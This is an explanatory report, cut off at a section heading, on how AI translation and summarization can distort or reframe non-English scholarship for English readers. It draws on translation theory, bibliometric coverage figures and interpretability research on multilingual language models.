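# How AI translation and summarization reframe non-English scholarship for English readers

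## How AI systems carry foreign-language research into English

Scholars publish research in dozens of languages, and people who read only English have always depended on translators, book reviewers, or colleagues who know the language to learn about it. Software can now do much of this work. A search tool can find an article in Portuguese, a translation system can turn it into English, and a chatbot can summarize it or answer questions about it. In this report, an *AI intermediary* is an AI system that does any of these things for an English reader. The *source text* is the work in its original language, and an *English version* is any English output based on it, from a full translation to a two-line answer.

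An AI translation or summary can get every date and name right and still drift towards the categories and debates of English-language scholarship, or lose a distinction that mattered where the author was writing. These shifts are probably harder to deal with than mistranslation, which is the more obvious danger. How often AI intermediaries cause them is hard to establish, partly because people who rely on an English version are usually the least able to compare it with the source text.

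### One article's journey

A historian in Braga might publish a thirty-page article in a small Portuguese journal about the *baldios*, upland commons that villagers in northern Portugal grazed together. The Salazar dictatorship planted forests on many of them from the late 1930s. Her argument would depend on the claim that a baldio belonged neither to the state nor to any private owner but to the villagers, so the foresters were taking the villagers' land.

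The article has to exist as digital text before an AI system can work on it. If the journal appears only on paper, someone must scan it and run optical character recognition, which turns the image of a page into searchable characters. That person decides whether to include the footnotes, the map and the archival appendix. The publisher supplies the metadata (title, abstract, keywords, language) and decides whether to pay for a DOI, the permanent identifier that large databases use to track articles. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025), in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, cite a survey in which 54% of the Latin American journals in a directory of open-access titles had no persistent identifier of any kind. Databases that rely on DOIs tend to miss what such journals publish.

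Next, an English reader searches for "enclosure of common land in Portugal", and the search system has to connect those words with a Portuguese text. It can translate the query, compare numerical representations of meaning across languages, or match the English abstract that many journals ask authors to supply. How it ranks the results then affects which articles the reader finds.

OpenAlex, a large free database of scholarly works, can mislabel non-English articles as English because it guesses an article's language by running a detection program on the abstract, or on the title if there is no abstract, and never on the full text. For *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) had fourteen people check a sample by hand, and the checkers determined the language of 5,747 articles. The researchers estimate that about 5.5 million Chinese articles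 are labeled as English. Labeling was far better for Portuguese, with more than nine in ten Portuguese labels correct, but OpenAlex still holds more Portuguese articles than it reports, since those with English abstracts are easily mislabeled.

A tool that ranks by citation count will tend to rank the Braga historian's article even lower, because most citations go to works in English. Pradier and colleagues examined nearly 1.5 billion citation links and found that 98.89% of the cited works were in English. The true figure is somewhat lower because their reference data are less complete for non-English publications.

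English has no exact equivalent for the Portuguese word *baldio*. A translator can use "common", "wasteland" or "communal land", or keep the Portuguese word and add a note, and each choice commits the reader to a different interpretation. A reader who finds the Portuguese research and asks an AI system to translate it sees only one of these choices and does not learn that there were others.

A summary loses more than a translation does, because reducing thirty pages to two hundred words means discarding nearly everything, perhaps including the historian's disagreement with an earlier Portuguese scholar, which is the reason she wrote the article. Readers of the summary will take whatever remains to be the article's subject. If a reader skips the summary and asks a chatbot whether Salazar's forestry policy was good for the environment, the reader's question determines the topic. The answer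 may mix a line from the article with English-language sources and what the model learned in training, and the reader may have no way to tell them apart. One product can run all these steps in seconds. If each step uses only the previous step's output, a distinction lost in translation cannot be recovered in the summary.

### Translation systems and language models

A dedicated translation system, such as Google Translate or DeepL in the form most studies have tested, only translates. Its developers train it on large amounts of text matched sentence by sentence with translations. From these pairs it learns to produce a probable English sentence for a Portuguese one that was not in its training data. The user picks the two languages and has little other control over the translation.

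A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly by predicting how text continues in an enormous body of writing in many languages, and is trained further to follow instructions. Translation is only one of its uses. A user can tell it to leave *baldio* in Portuguese, explain the word in a note, or write for undergraduates. The same flexibility allows it to condense, smooth and explain without being asked, which makes the line between translating a text and rewriting it less firm.

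Both kinds of system depend heavily on their training data. Ayeni, Kulczycki and Bowker explain in *Machine Translation in Scholarly Publishing* (2025) that quality tends to be higher for widely used languages, common subjects and text types that are easy to collect. Training data is plentiful for Portuguese but presumably scarcer for forestry law of the 1930s.

Language models and conventional translation tools can preserve factual content about equally well. In *Science Across Languages*, Kleidermacher and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, to translate six scientific articles from English into 28 languages. They then had the model write fifty multiple-choice questions on each original and answer them from the translation alone. It scored 96.0% with its own plain-text translations and 95.8% with Google Translate's, against 97.3% with the English originals.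 This is good evidence that the translations preserved the details, but the texts were translated out of English, and questions about findings would hardly detect a change of emphasis. Fifteen researchers also read their own papers in their native languages, and a third of them complained that the model had translated many technical terms they would have left in English. An English reader of the baldio article might likewise prefer some terms left in the original language.

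### Error, omission and reframing

An English version can go wrong in three ways, which one sentence can illustrate. Suppose the historian writes in Portuguese: "In 1941 the Forest Service closed the baldio, and the villagers, who grazed their animals there, lost their livelihood."

An *error* makes the English false to the source: "In 1941 the Forest Service closed the vacant lot, and the villagers, who grazed their animals there, lost their livelihood." *Baldio* does not mean a vacant lot here, though it can in everyday Portuguese. Anyone who knows both languages and a little of the context can point to the wrong words.

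An *omission* leaves something out. For example, the sentence "In 1941 the Forest Service closed the baldio" is true but leaves out the villagers. Omissions can have mundane causes. Kleidermacher and Zou found that characters such as "<" sometimes made GPT-4o cut an article's text short, until they added an instruction to their prompt forbidding it.

*Reframing* changes a work's categories, emphasis, stance or assumed background, even where each sentence is defensible. An example is this sentence about Portugal: "In 1941 a government reforestation scheme on common land displaced traditional grazing." It reduces people's loss of their living to a side effect of environmental policy. "Traditional" suggests that the practice was already dying out, and "common land" may make English readers think of English enclosure. A bilingual proofreader might well let the sentence pass, but someone who knows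 the debates among Portuguese historians would be more likely to object.

Reframing need not involve English. A Portuguese civil servant summarizing the article for a minister could produce much the same sentence. A narrower concern is *Anglophone framing*, which is reframing that moves a work towards the categories or assumptions usual in English-language writing. The three kinds can also overlap, since a summary that repeatedly omits the villagers reframes the article by omission alone. Translators disagree about how much a faithful version may change the original.

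### How much research is at stake

English readers often hear that nearly all research is already in English. If it were, how AI translates and summarizes foreign-language work would matter little. Mehta (2021), in *Why we need to break down the language divide in scientific publishing*, puts the English share of scientific publications at an estimated 98%, and Kleidermacher and Zou give about the same figure for peer-reviewed articles.

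The 98% figure has a narrower base than its wording suggests. Kleidermacher and Zou take it from Liu's *The changing role of non-English papers in scholarly communication* (2016), which uses three journal indexes in Web of Science, a commercial database that selects the journals it covers. Ramírez-Castañeda's *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* (2020) gives the same figure but credits Michael Gordin's *Scientific Babel* (2015), a history of the languages of science, and adds that the figure applies especially to the natural and basic sciences. Later writers have tended to drop that qualification. Even in those indexes, Liu found that non-English papers had played an important part in the arts and humanities since 1975, according to the abstract in EASE's *Non-English papers in scholarly communication* (2017), a digest from an association of science editors.

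People have long used selective indexes to judge which languages scientists publish in. Eugene Garfield, who founded the company behind the Science Citation Index, did this in *English Spoken Here*. He conceded that the index's journals were only a portion of what scientists publish, but called them the most important portion.

Kulczycki, Guns and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Publishing in the Social Sciences and Humanities*, used the databases in which the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Flanders, Norway, Poland and Slovenia record their own researchers' output. These held 164,218 peer-reviewed articles in the social sciences and humanities for 2013 to 2015, of which 57.2% were in local languages and 37.9% in English. Web of Science covered 3.4% of the local-language articles and 58.5% of the English ones. Scopus, its main commercial rival, covered 8.0% and 65.9%.

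Both sets of numbers can be right because they measure different things. The 98% is the share of indexed work that is in English, while the 3.4% is the share of local-language work that gets indexed. The European figures imply that researchers wrote about 62,000 articles in English and 94,000 in local languages, so fewer than four in ten were in English. But Web of Science held roughly 36,000 of the English articles and only 3,200 of the local-language ones, which makes the English share look like about nine in ten to anyone who checks only that index. The fields also differ, since the 98% combines history with physics and medicine, where hardly anyone publishes in another language.

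Broader collections give smaller English shares, as the following figures show. Dimensions, in the second row, is another large bibliographic database.

| Collection | What it covers | Share in English | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Articles in all fields, 2000–2020 | 96.4% | Céspedes and colleagues |
| Dimensions | Articles in all fields, 2023 | 85.5% | Pradier and colleagues |
| OpenAlex, by its own labels | Articles in all fields, 2000–2020 | 75% | Céspedes and colleagues |
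| OpenAlex, corrected by hand-checking | Articles in all fields, 2000–2020 | about 68% | Céspedes and colleagues |
| Seven national databases | Social sciences and humanities, 2013–2015 | 37.9% | Kulczycki and colleagues |

The last row is not representative of the world. Poland supplied more than half of the seven-country articles and publishes about three quarters of its own in Polish. Without Poland, the local-language share drops from 57% to about 35%. The data are also more than ten years old, and Portugal is not among the seven countries. Pradier and colleagues found Portugal considerably more anglicized than France or Spain and at the opposite extreme from Brazil, so an article like the Braga historian's would be more typical of São Paulo. Still, Portuguese as a whole was one of only three languages, along with Spanish and Indonesian, that expanded faster than English between 1990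 and 2023.

A chatbot with web access may find an article that neither Scopus nor the other commercial index lists. The coverage figures therefore measure gaps in those two databases, and are only indirect evidence of gaps in what AI systems can find.

### What researchers use these tools for

There is little evidence on how people read foreign scholarship through AI. The review by Ayeni and colleagues is the fullest survey of related research. They searched nine databases, in four languages, for work from January 2017 to September 2023 on machine translation in scholarly publishing, and kept 39 of the 875 papers they screened.

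All 39 studies that Ayeni and colleagues reviewed involved English, and 25 involved translation into it. The main use they identified, though, was by authors with limited English who needed to publish in it. Such authors know what their article means and can at least try to correct the output. Only three studies dealt with discovering literature in another language. Sixteen evaluated translation quality, twelve built new tools, and ten concerned the writing of scholarly texts. Nine worked with tools trained only on abstracts, which are much shorter than a full history article.

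The review also mostly covers research on tools that predate chatbots. Google Translate appears in eighteen of the studies and a large language model in one, and the search terms did not include language models. Its findings on how well the tools perform are therefore dated, though its finding about who uses them, and for what, may be less so. Fragkou (2026), in *Translation as Epistemic Infrastructure*, still describes machine translation as a tool that people use mostly to get work into English and seldom to read work in other languages, but she takes this from a 2025 article by Colin-Arce and Amell and offers no new count.

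Recent AI translation projects mostly help people take part in journals and conferences. *Breaking Down Language Barriers to Reduce Information Privilege in Scholarly Communication* (Bowker, Amano and Burton-Jones, 2026) describes an information-systems journal that used AI translation to run peer review in five languages, and a 2025 conservation congress that offered live translation into more than sixty. It lists invented content and embedded cultural bias among the problems that such projects still have to solve. These examples don't show how often English-speaking scholars use chatbots to translate foreign-language articles, or what they do with the results.

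Ayeni and colleagues used machine translation in their own review. They worked in English, French, Spanish and Polish, but their searches also found articles in Bulgarian, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish, which they machine-translated into English to decide whether to include them. The Portuguese article turned up because it had Spanish metadata. They observe that machine translation, despite its faults, lets a reader who already knows a topic follow an article's essential points. They knew their topic very well and needed to understand only enough to make that decision. Someone who first encounters the baldios in an English summary lacks that background and needs to understand more.

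## What a faithful English version has to preserve

How much an English version has to keep depends on what its reader wants to do with it. Ayeni and colleagues needed only enough to decide whether an article belonged in their review. A historian who wants to cite the article on the baldios, or argue with it, needs to know what the author claims, how firmly she claims it and whom she disagrees with. No translation keeps everything, because meanings in Portuguese and English don't correspond exactly, so a useful standard has to specify which losses matter.

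Translation studies, the academic study of how people translate and with what effects, offers several such standards. Most come from work on literature and political texts, so they need some adjusting to fit a history or social science article.

### Fluency and its costs

In an 1813 lecture, the German philosopher Friedrich Schleiermacher said that a translator can either bring the reader to the author or bring the author to the reader. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), the American translator and theorist Lawrence Venuti used this distinction to criticize English-language publishing. He contrasted *domestication*, which makes a translation read like a native English text, with *foreignization*, which leaves signs that the text is foreign, such as unusual syntax or vocabulary. Venuti argued that British and American publishers and reviewers reward fluent translations so consistently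 that readers forget there was a translator and mistake their own culture's values for the author's.

By Venuti's standard, an English version of the baldio article fails if it reads as though a British historian had written it. The villagers would become "commoners" and the forestry campaign "enclosure", and nothing would prompt readers to wonder whether Portuguese historians think in these terms. Venuti describes the risk well, but foreignization is an awkward remedy for scholarship, because readers who may enjoy strange English in a novel may conclude from it that a scholar is confused.

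An English version can be clear without sounding familiar. It can use short, plain sentences and still keep the Portuguese word *baldio*. *Academics in the semi-periphery* (Cussel, Raigal-Aran and Barranco, 2024) quotes guidelines for translating social science, published by the American Council of Learned Societies in 2006, under which a translation must be comprehensible but doesn't have to sound like the work of a social scientist from the reader's own culture. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset proposed something similar in 1937. *Translating Academia* (Bielsa, 2024) quotes his wish for translations that would be ugly and hard to read but very clear, with copious footnotes if necessary.

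Antoine Berman, a French translator and philosopher, described in more detail what fluency does to a text. His 1985 essay, titled "Translation and the Trials of the Foreign" in English, lists twelve "deforming tendencies" that translators of literary prose follow, mostly without noticing. Eight matter chiefly for literature: lengthening a text, making it more elegant, replacing vivid words with flat ones, losing its rhythm, breaking up its characteristic sentence patterns, replacing its idioms with familiar ones, erasing or caricaturing dialect, and hiding its mix of languages.

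Berman's other four tendencies could damage a history article as easily as a novel. *Rationalization* rearranges the author's sentences into a neater order. *Clarification* makes definite what the author left open. The Portuguese phrase *fechou-se o baldio* means "the baldio was closed", with no mention of who closed it, but a translator who prefers active English may write "the Forest Service closed the baldio". *Quantitative impoverishment* uses one word where the author used several. A historian might distinguish a *vizinho*, a householder with rights in the village, from a *morador*, who merely lived there. If the translation uses "villager" for both, the reader can't tell who had a claim to the land.

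Berman also noticed that important words in a text often form a network, which translators destroy by treating each word separately. In Portuguese, *povo* means the people, *povoamento* can mean settlement or the planting of forest, and *despovoamento* is depopulation. A Portuguese author can suggest in one sentence that the state peopled the hills with pines and emptied them of people. "Villagers", "afforestation" and "depopulation" are all correct translations, but they lose the connection between the Portuguese words.

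### Habit and framing

In *Descriptive Translation Studies and Beyond* (1995), the Israeli scholar Gideon Toury proposed two laws to describe what translators do, rather than prescribe what they should do. Under his *law of growing standardization*, translators tend to replace an author's unusual combinations of words with ones already common in the language they are translating into. Under his law of interference, translations also carry over features of the source language. Toury thought that people tolerate interference more readily when the source language is the more prestigious of the two. If he was right, translations from Portuguese into English, the more prestigious language, should lean towards standardization.

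Toury's law of standardization predicts that translations of scholarly texts are likely to fail where the author deliberately departs from the usual wording, though Toury would not have called standardization itself a failure. If the Braga historian calls the foresters' arrival an *ocupação* (occupation) for its military association, a translator may well soften it to "acquisition", the sort of word readers expect in a history of forestry.

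In *Translation and Conflict* (2006), the Egyptian translation scholar Mona Baker examines the part translators play in political disputes. She starts from the idea that people make sense of events through narratives, which for her include the explanations academic disciplines give of their subjects. Translators and publishers can reframe a narrative even when its sentences are translated accurately. Baker describes four ways of doing this: presenting the text in a new time or place, selecting and omitting material, changing the labels for people and events, and altering how the participants stand towards one another and the reader.

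An editor who put the baldio article in a collection on carbon capture would reframe it without changing the text. The choice of labels can also reframe a text. The Portuguese dictatorship called its 1961–1974 war in Africa the *guerra do Ultramar*, or overseas war. Portuguese historians now usually call it the colonial war, and in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique it is known as a war of liberation. If a translator writes "colonial war" throughout, readers can't tell when a historian is quoting the regime. Baker doubts that any translator can be neutral. On her account, a scholarly translation would fail if English readers got a different story from the author's and had no way to know that someone had changed it.

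*Translation and Epistemicide* (Price, 2023) cites research on nineteenth-century French colonialists who translated Ibn Khaldun, the fourteenth-century North African historian, in terms of their own racial categories. They then used the translation to justify a policy of divide and rule.

### Bennett's argument about epistemicide

Karen Bennett, a translation scholar in Lisbon, began translating Portuguese academics in the early 1990s. In *Academic Writing in Portugal*, Bennett (2011) recalls thinking at first that her clients did not know how to write. She changed her mind when she found the same long, ornate and indirect prose in Portuguese books, journals and lectures. It seemed to her a separate scholarly tradition with its own assumptions about knowledge. She argued that rewriting it for English journals could destroy those assumptions, and she called this destruction *epistemicide*.

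The word "epistemicide" comes from Boaventura de Sousa Santos, a Portuguese sociologist. He accused modern science of protecting its authority by destroying rival forms of knowledge, along with the social practices that depended on them. Santos wrote mainly about relations between the West and the rest of the world, but Bennett applied his term within Europe, to the humanities in Portugal.

Bennett's clearest demonstration is a comparison of two published passages of literary criticism in *Critical Language Study and Translation* (2006). In one, David Frier writes in English about the stories of Miguel Torga. He says that a story contains a role reversal, gives evidence from the text and draws a conclusion. In the other, Maria Helena Varela writes in Portuguese about the essayist Eduardo Lourenço. She opens with a 98-word sentence and proceeds by paradoxes such as *messianidade sem Messias*,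 "messianity without a Messiah". Her main idea, that Portugal keeps up the cult of a mythical past although the object of the cult has gone, comes near the end.

Bennett thinks Frier and Varela differ in much more than ornament. Frier treats the story as an object that anyone can inspect and uses evidence to support a claim about it. Varela uses Lourenço's essays as a starting point for her own reflections, and she acts out the empty ritual she describes by writing prose that refers to very little outside itself. A translator who moved Varela's main idea to the front and arranged the rest as evidence would turn her essay into an argument like Frier's, resting on grounds she never offered. Bennett therefore holds that rewriting can destroy an argument's basis as well as its style. She thinks the translator can either refuse the job or get permission to write what amounts to a new text, and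 that the Portuguese way of reasoning disappears in both cases.

Bennett may overstate how much Varela's idea depends on its wording, since Bennett herself explains it in a few plain English sentences. Still, a reader of that explanation learns Varela's conclusion but doesn't follow the reasoning behind it. The problem probably extends beyond Portuguese. Bielsa writes that the preference for plain English also marginalizes the more dialectical syntax of prestigious German, French and Spanish academic prose.

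To find out how common such writing was in Portugal, Bennett assembled 408 academic texts that clients had sent her for translation over about ten years. She scored each by hand for how far it departed from English conventions. The scores varied strongly with discipline, and *English Academic Discourse* (Bennett, 2008) concluded that the Portuguese humanities had a thriving discourse of their own. Bennett traced it to the Reformation, when Catholics and Protestants cultivated rival styles of writing. However, she was the only scorer, and a text's score depended largely on how much rewriting it needed. The collection is good evidence of what a translator has to change, but much weaker evidence of what the writers believed about knowledge.

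Many of Bennett's changes look harmless. One abstract discussed boats, shipbuilding traditions and coastal tourism for about fifty words before introducing its subject, a planned museum, so she put the museum first. She split a long sentence about the Lisbon earthquake into three. To satisfy English conventions, she also had to replace the historical present with the past tense and neutralize figurative language, such as a description of wounded timber screaming during the building of a chapel organ.

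Other changes affect what the author is committed to. Portuguese academics often introduce a claim with a formula such as *é talvez de admitir que* ("it may be admitted that"). A translator who cuts it to be more direct, without adding "perhaps", makes the claim stronger. Another formula in Bennett's collection, "only an excessively elitist idea of collective behaviour could believe that", attacks other scholars, and she lists it among the elaborate phrases that English conventions rule out. Even translating *entre nós* ("among us") as "in Portugal" turns a remark to fellow citizens into a report about a country.

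Bennett also surveyed Portuguese researchers, mainly in the humanities and social sciences, and received 192 replies to 590 questionnaires sent out in 2002 and 2008. The 2002 round supplied the evidence for Bennett (2007), *Epistemicide! The tale of a predatory discourse*, the article that made the term known in translation studies. Across both rounds, 42% of respondents said that English and Portuguese academic prose in their field were a little different, and 33% said quite different. Of the 117 who wrote directly in English, only five were unaware of changing their style. About 45% of respondents thought that the dominance of English put Portuguese researchers at a disadvantage, and 35% did not.

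The replies support Bennett's claim that there are two styles. They give less support to the claim that there are two ways of knowing, since the most common answer was "a little different". In reply to an open question, a small but real minority of 22 people complained that English standardized thought.

### A multilingual revision

In *Footprints in the text* (2012), Bennett reports that younger Portuguese historians were writing more simply and concisely, much as English historians do, and suggests that the influence of translations may be part of the reason. A historian in Braga today might therefore write in a style that needs little rewriting, though her concepts and the debates she joins would still be Portuguese.

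Bennett later revised the theory, which she had developed when the dominance of English looked unassailable. In *Translating Knowledge in the Translingual Paradigm* (2017), she points to newer research suggesting that scholars who are not native speakers have more power than she had assumed. They are also changing English by mixing in forms that express local identities. In *Translating knowledge in the multilingual paradigm* (2023), she emphasizes how many scholars now write in a second language, translate themselves or work with language editors, which makes it hard to separate originals from translations. She proposes a broader idea of translation, which in the 2017 talk she compared to medieval practice, where writers recreated ideas without worrying about ownership or linguistic correctness.

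This broader idea suits authors who remake their own work in English. It is less useful to a reader who asks a chatbot for an English version of someone else's article, because that reader needs to know what the author wrote. Fragkou is more hopeful, and argues that translation can repair the harm if it runs in both directions, credits translators, leaves authors in control of translated versions and is free to read. This proposal faces the same difficulty, because an author has no control over a version that a stranger generates in private.

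Bennett still uses the word "epistemicide", but in a sense closer to Santos's. In *(Inter-)Epistemic Translation*, Bennett and Neves (2024) apply it to Eastern and indigenous knowledge that loses its authority when people reclassify it as "myth", "tradition" or "belief". *Epistemicide and Open Science Communication*, a book chapter that reviews the responses to Bennett, also limits the scope of the claim because researchers now combine languages when they communicate science online. Others have widened the claim, even accusing AI of automating epistemicide.

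### What scholars want for their own articles

Cussel and colleagues object that the term does not fit southern Europe, because Santos used it to criticize colonialism, and Spain and Portugal were colonizers. In 2022, Cussel and colleagues interviewed 17 academics in Spain, eight from sociology and nine from translation studies, to learn how scholars experience translation into English. All had commissioned English translations of their own work.

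Most of the interviewees wanted what Bielsa calls *assimilatory* translation, which fits a text to the conventions of the receiving culture and hides that it is a translation. This is close to Venuti's domestication. One interviewee said that readers should not be able to notice that a Catalan had written the text. The translation scholars were especially keen on assimilatory translation, even though they must have known the arguments against it. The article's abstract attributes the preference to all the interviewees, but the interviews include exceptions. Several established translation scholars wanted to keep their own voices in English, and one liked to leave some of her sentences rather long.

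Questions about epistemological difficulties mostly puzzled the interviewees. They saw their discipline as international, and several said that a journal article follows the same norms in English, Catalan and Spanish. One sociologist doubted that there was a body of local concepts strong enough for translation to endanger. The interviewees did describe narrower problems. Sociologists disliked having to quote their research subjects in English, because the original wording carried social information, and some interviewees felt that foreign readers treated research on Spain as merely local.

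The interviews count against Bennett's broadest claim. If English were destroying a way of knowing that these scholars relied on, at least some of them should have missed it. Their preference for standard English is weaker evidence, since Bennett would expect it from people whose careers depend on publishing in English. Cussel and colleagues also explain the preference partly by the pressure to publish. The interviewees used words such as "tyranny" and "imposition" for the dominance of English journals. One said that he structured his drafts, almost unconsciously, as if he were writing in English, which looks very like the drift towards a single academic style that Bennett predicted.

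But if both complaints and contentment confirm a theory, it is hard to test. A more informative test would give specialists the original drafts and the English articles and ask whether the reasoning had changed, which neither the survey nor the interviews did. For now, "epistemicide" seems too strong a word for most articles in sociology or translation studies, but it may fit essays like Varela's, whose reasoning depends on their form.

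Whatever the interviews imply for Bennett's argument, they don't show that authors would accept assimilation by an AI intermediary. The Spanish academics chose to address English readers. They gave their translators glossaries, checked the terminology, discussed difficult passages, and explained political parties and trade unions that foreigners would not know. The Braga historian wrote for Portuguese readers and may never learn that an English version of her article exists.

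### A working checklist

A faithful English version can be as idiomatic as its readers like if they can still recover what the author argued. Anyone who compares it with the source text can check six things.

| What to preserve | Question to ask | Example of a failure in the baldio article |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Do the key terms keep their meanings and stay distinct from one another? | "Villager" stands for both *vizinho* and *morador* |
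| Claims and their strength | Is each claim as firm, or as tentative, as in the source text? | "May have driven families away" becomes "drove families away" |
| Stance | Can the reader tell what the author condemns, approves or merely reports? | "Occupation" becomes "acquisition" |
| Form of argument | Does the reasoning reach its conclusion by the same route? | Villagers' petitions, from which the author builds her case, become illustrations of a thesis in the first line |
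| References to local debates | Does the reader learn whom the author is answering? | The disagreement with an earlier Portuguese scholar disappears |
| Names for people, places and events | Whose names are these, and does the reader know? | The regime's "overseas war" becomes "colonial war" inside a quotation |

The most serious losses usually involve a *locally important distinction*, a difference between concepts, groups, events or schools that specialists working in the source language consider necessary to the argument. Losing one such distinction can cause several failures. If an English version uses the same word for *vizinho* and *morador*, it loses both the historian's concept and the support for her claim about who owned the land.

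A full translation should preserve all six points. A 200-word summary cannot reproduce the form of an argument, but it can describe it, for instance as reasoning from villagers' petitions rather than from forestry statistics. An answer to a narrow question may need to preserve only the relevant claims, with their strength, stance and names. What to preserve also depends on the type of source text. The form of the argument matters more than almost anything else in an essay like Varela's, but much less in a table of tree plantings.

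## Where English framing enters the system

If an English version calls both the *vizinho* and the *morador* a "villager", anyone who knows Portuguese can spot the lost distinction, but its cause is harder to find. The model may have learned from translations that used "villager" for both. It may process Portuguese internally in a form close to English, which has no everyday pair of words for the two. Its developer may have trained it to write simply. Or the system may have answered from an English survey of rural Portugal without ever opening the historian's article.

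The remedy depends on the cause. A glossary in the prompt might restore the two terms if the model merely tends to merge them, but it can't make a search tool retrieve Portuguese articles. Back-translation, which means translating the English version back into Portuguese to compare it with the original, can show that two terms have merged but not why.

### Training text

Most large language models are trained on far more English than any other language. *Translation in the Wild* (Balashov 2025), a review of how these models translate, estimates that all other languages together usually make up 3–10% of the training text. The estimate is broad and rests partly on research from 2022, and some newer models use a more balanced mixture. Still, a typical model's training text probably includes a lot about English enclosure and very little about the baldios. When the model has to explain something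 that the Portuguese article leaves unsaid, it is more likely to draw on the English case.

The share of English doesn't explain how these models learn to translate at all, since their main training includes no translation exercises. Balashov's best evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Briakou and colleagues searched the training text of PaLM, a 2022 Google model, for passages in more than one language. Only 1.4% of the passages qualified, and only 0.34% contained a sentence together with its translation. But the collection was so large that these passages still contained more than 30 million translated pairs, covering 44 languages and always with English on one side.

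Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models with and without these pairs. Without the pairs, a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored about 7.4 points lower when translating into English on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. A model eight times as large lost only two or three points, so it must have learned much of its translating some other way.

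Balashov suggests that models also connect texts on the same subject by different people in different languages, such as an English article on climate change and a German one on *Klimawandel*. He calls learning from translated pairs "local" learning and this second kind "global" learning. This is still a hypothesis, and he proposes experiments to test it.

Both ways of learning could produce Anglophone framing. A model that learns from translated pairs picks up the translators' habits. If bilingual websites usually translate *baldio* as "wasteland", the model will tend to do the same. Global learning might link *baldio* to the English texts that look most similar, which could well be about English commons and their enclosure. That would be worse than a poor word choice because it would bring in a foreign debate. Balashov's review includes no test of this on scholarly concepts, so how often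 it happens is unknown.

If the reframing comes from training text, the same familiar English word should replace a local term in article after article. Models from different developers should often use the same word, since they are trained on much the same web pages. The habit may have begun with human translators, whose work is part of the training text. Toury's law of standardization describes the same tendency in them.

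Balashov expects models to translate common phrases in a fixed, literal way and to paraphrase rare ones. If he is right, a term that the Braga historian coined would be at greater risk of being reframed than an ordinary word, because a paraphrase leaves more room for English categories.

### What researchers find in the middle layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often thirty or more. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and a final step converts the last layer's numbers into a word. With a technique called the *logit lens*, researchers can apply that final step to a middle layer's numbers to see which word the model would produce if processing stopped there.

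Balashov describes a 2024 experiment in which Wendler and colleagues had Meta's Llama-2 translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. The model produced the correct Chinese character, but the logit lens showed the English word "flower" in its middle layers. Results like this led to the idea that multilingual models "think in English".

The evidence doesn't show that this is literally true. If it were, the model would turn the Portuguese concepts in the baldio article into English ones before choosing any words, and no instruction about wording could restore them.

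Some of the English may come from the logit lens itself. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same internal states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens found the most English. The *tuned lens*, a corrected version that allows for differences between the middle and final layers, pointed more to the languages of the task. So did a statistical method that ignores words and matches each state to the language whose typical pattern of numbers it most resembles.

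The logit lens reads every state through the model's output vocabulary, which favors English words. The tuned lens may have the opposite bias. It learns to predict the last layer, so it may show the final language too early. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, because there is no independent record of a model's "internal language" to check them against. The lean towards English was strong in Llama-2 but much weaker in Apertus, which handles many more languages well. All the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so current chatbots may differ.

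Even where the English signal is real, it may have nothing to do with meaning. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the model's internal state from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time, to see what changed.

In the main model tested, a small, 34-layer version of Google's Gemma 3, copying in a state at about layer 16 from a translation into English made most of the failing runs switch to English. This worked equally well when the state came from a different sentence. Content began to carry over only at layer 17, where a state from the same sentence improved the translation and a state from another sentence made it worse. The choice of a particular language other than English came later, at about layer 24. The order was the same in two other models. The early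 English signal therefore seems to work like an instruction to write in English, and the sentence's meaning arrives separately.

Other experiments in Balashov's review also suggest that models represent meaning partly separately from language. Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's internal states for the same word in several languages and inserted the average into the model as it translated. This improved its translations.

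Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that it used largely the same internal components for "small" and "opposite" in all three languages. English still had an advantage, because the link from the shared idea of bigness to the word "big" was stronger than the links to its French and Chinese equivalents.

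These experiments used words such as "flower", "lemon" and "small", which have close equivalents in most languages. When the lens shows "flower", the model's internal state may mean exactly what *fleur* means. *Baldio* is a much harder case, because the lens can't show whether the model has preserved its meaning. If the lens shows "villager" for both *vizinho* and *morador* at a middle layer, the model may have merged the two ideas, or it may represent them differently, with "villager" as the nearest available word for both.

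A researcher would have to show two things to prove that English concepts had shaped the output: that the internal states for the two words had become indistinguishable, and that the English version lost the distinction as a result. None of these studies did that. An English-like state is also less surprising when the user has asked for English.

When summarizing, a model might also write the summary internally in one language and then translate it. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this. They had models summarize 200 English news articles in 24 languages, and examined the layers of three small models for 12 of those languages, none of which uses the Latin alphabet.

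Words from an English summary were largely absent from the middle layers, where they should have appeared if the models had summarized in English first. Words in the target language and the content of the summary emerged together, late in the process. Invented names and numbers became likely at about the same layers. Details that the models wrongly left out had almost no probability at any layer, so the researchers could not find a point where the models dropped them.

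Ryu and colleagues used the logit lens, which has a known bias, and studied summaries from English into another language. A model that summarizes the baldio article in English might work differently. Still, their results make it doubtful that one-step summarization includes a separate translation stage where the damage happens.

The order of translation and summarization can matter when a user or product does them separately. In one example, the reference summary was that a man had been accused of manipulating a Wikipedia biography. When a model translated the article into Korean and then summarized the translation, it presented the manipulation as the reason for sanctions against him. When the same model produced a summary in one step, it presented the manipulation only as a suspicion. This is a single example, but it shows a claim becoming firmer without English categories being involved.

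### Later training and content policies

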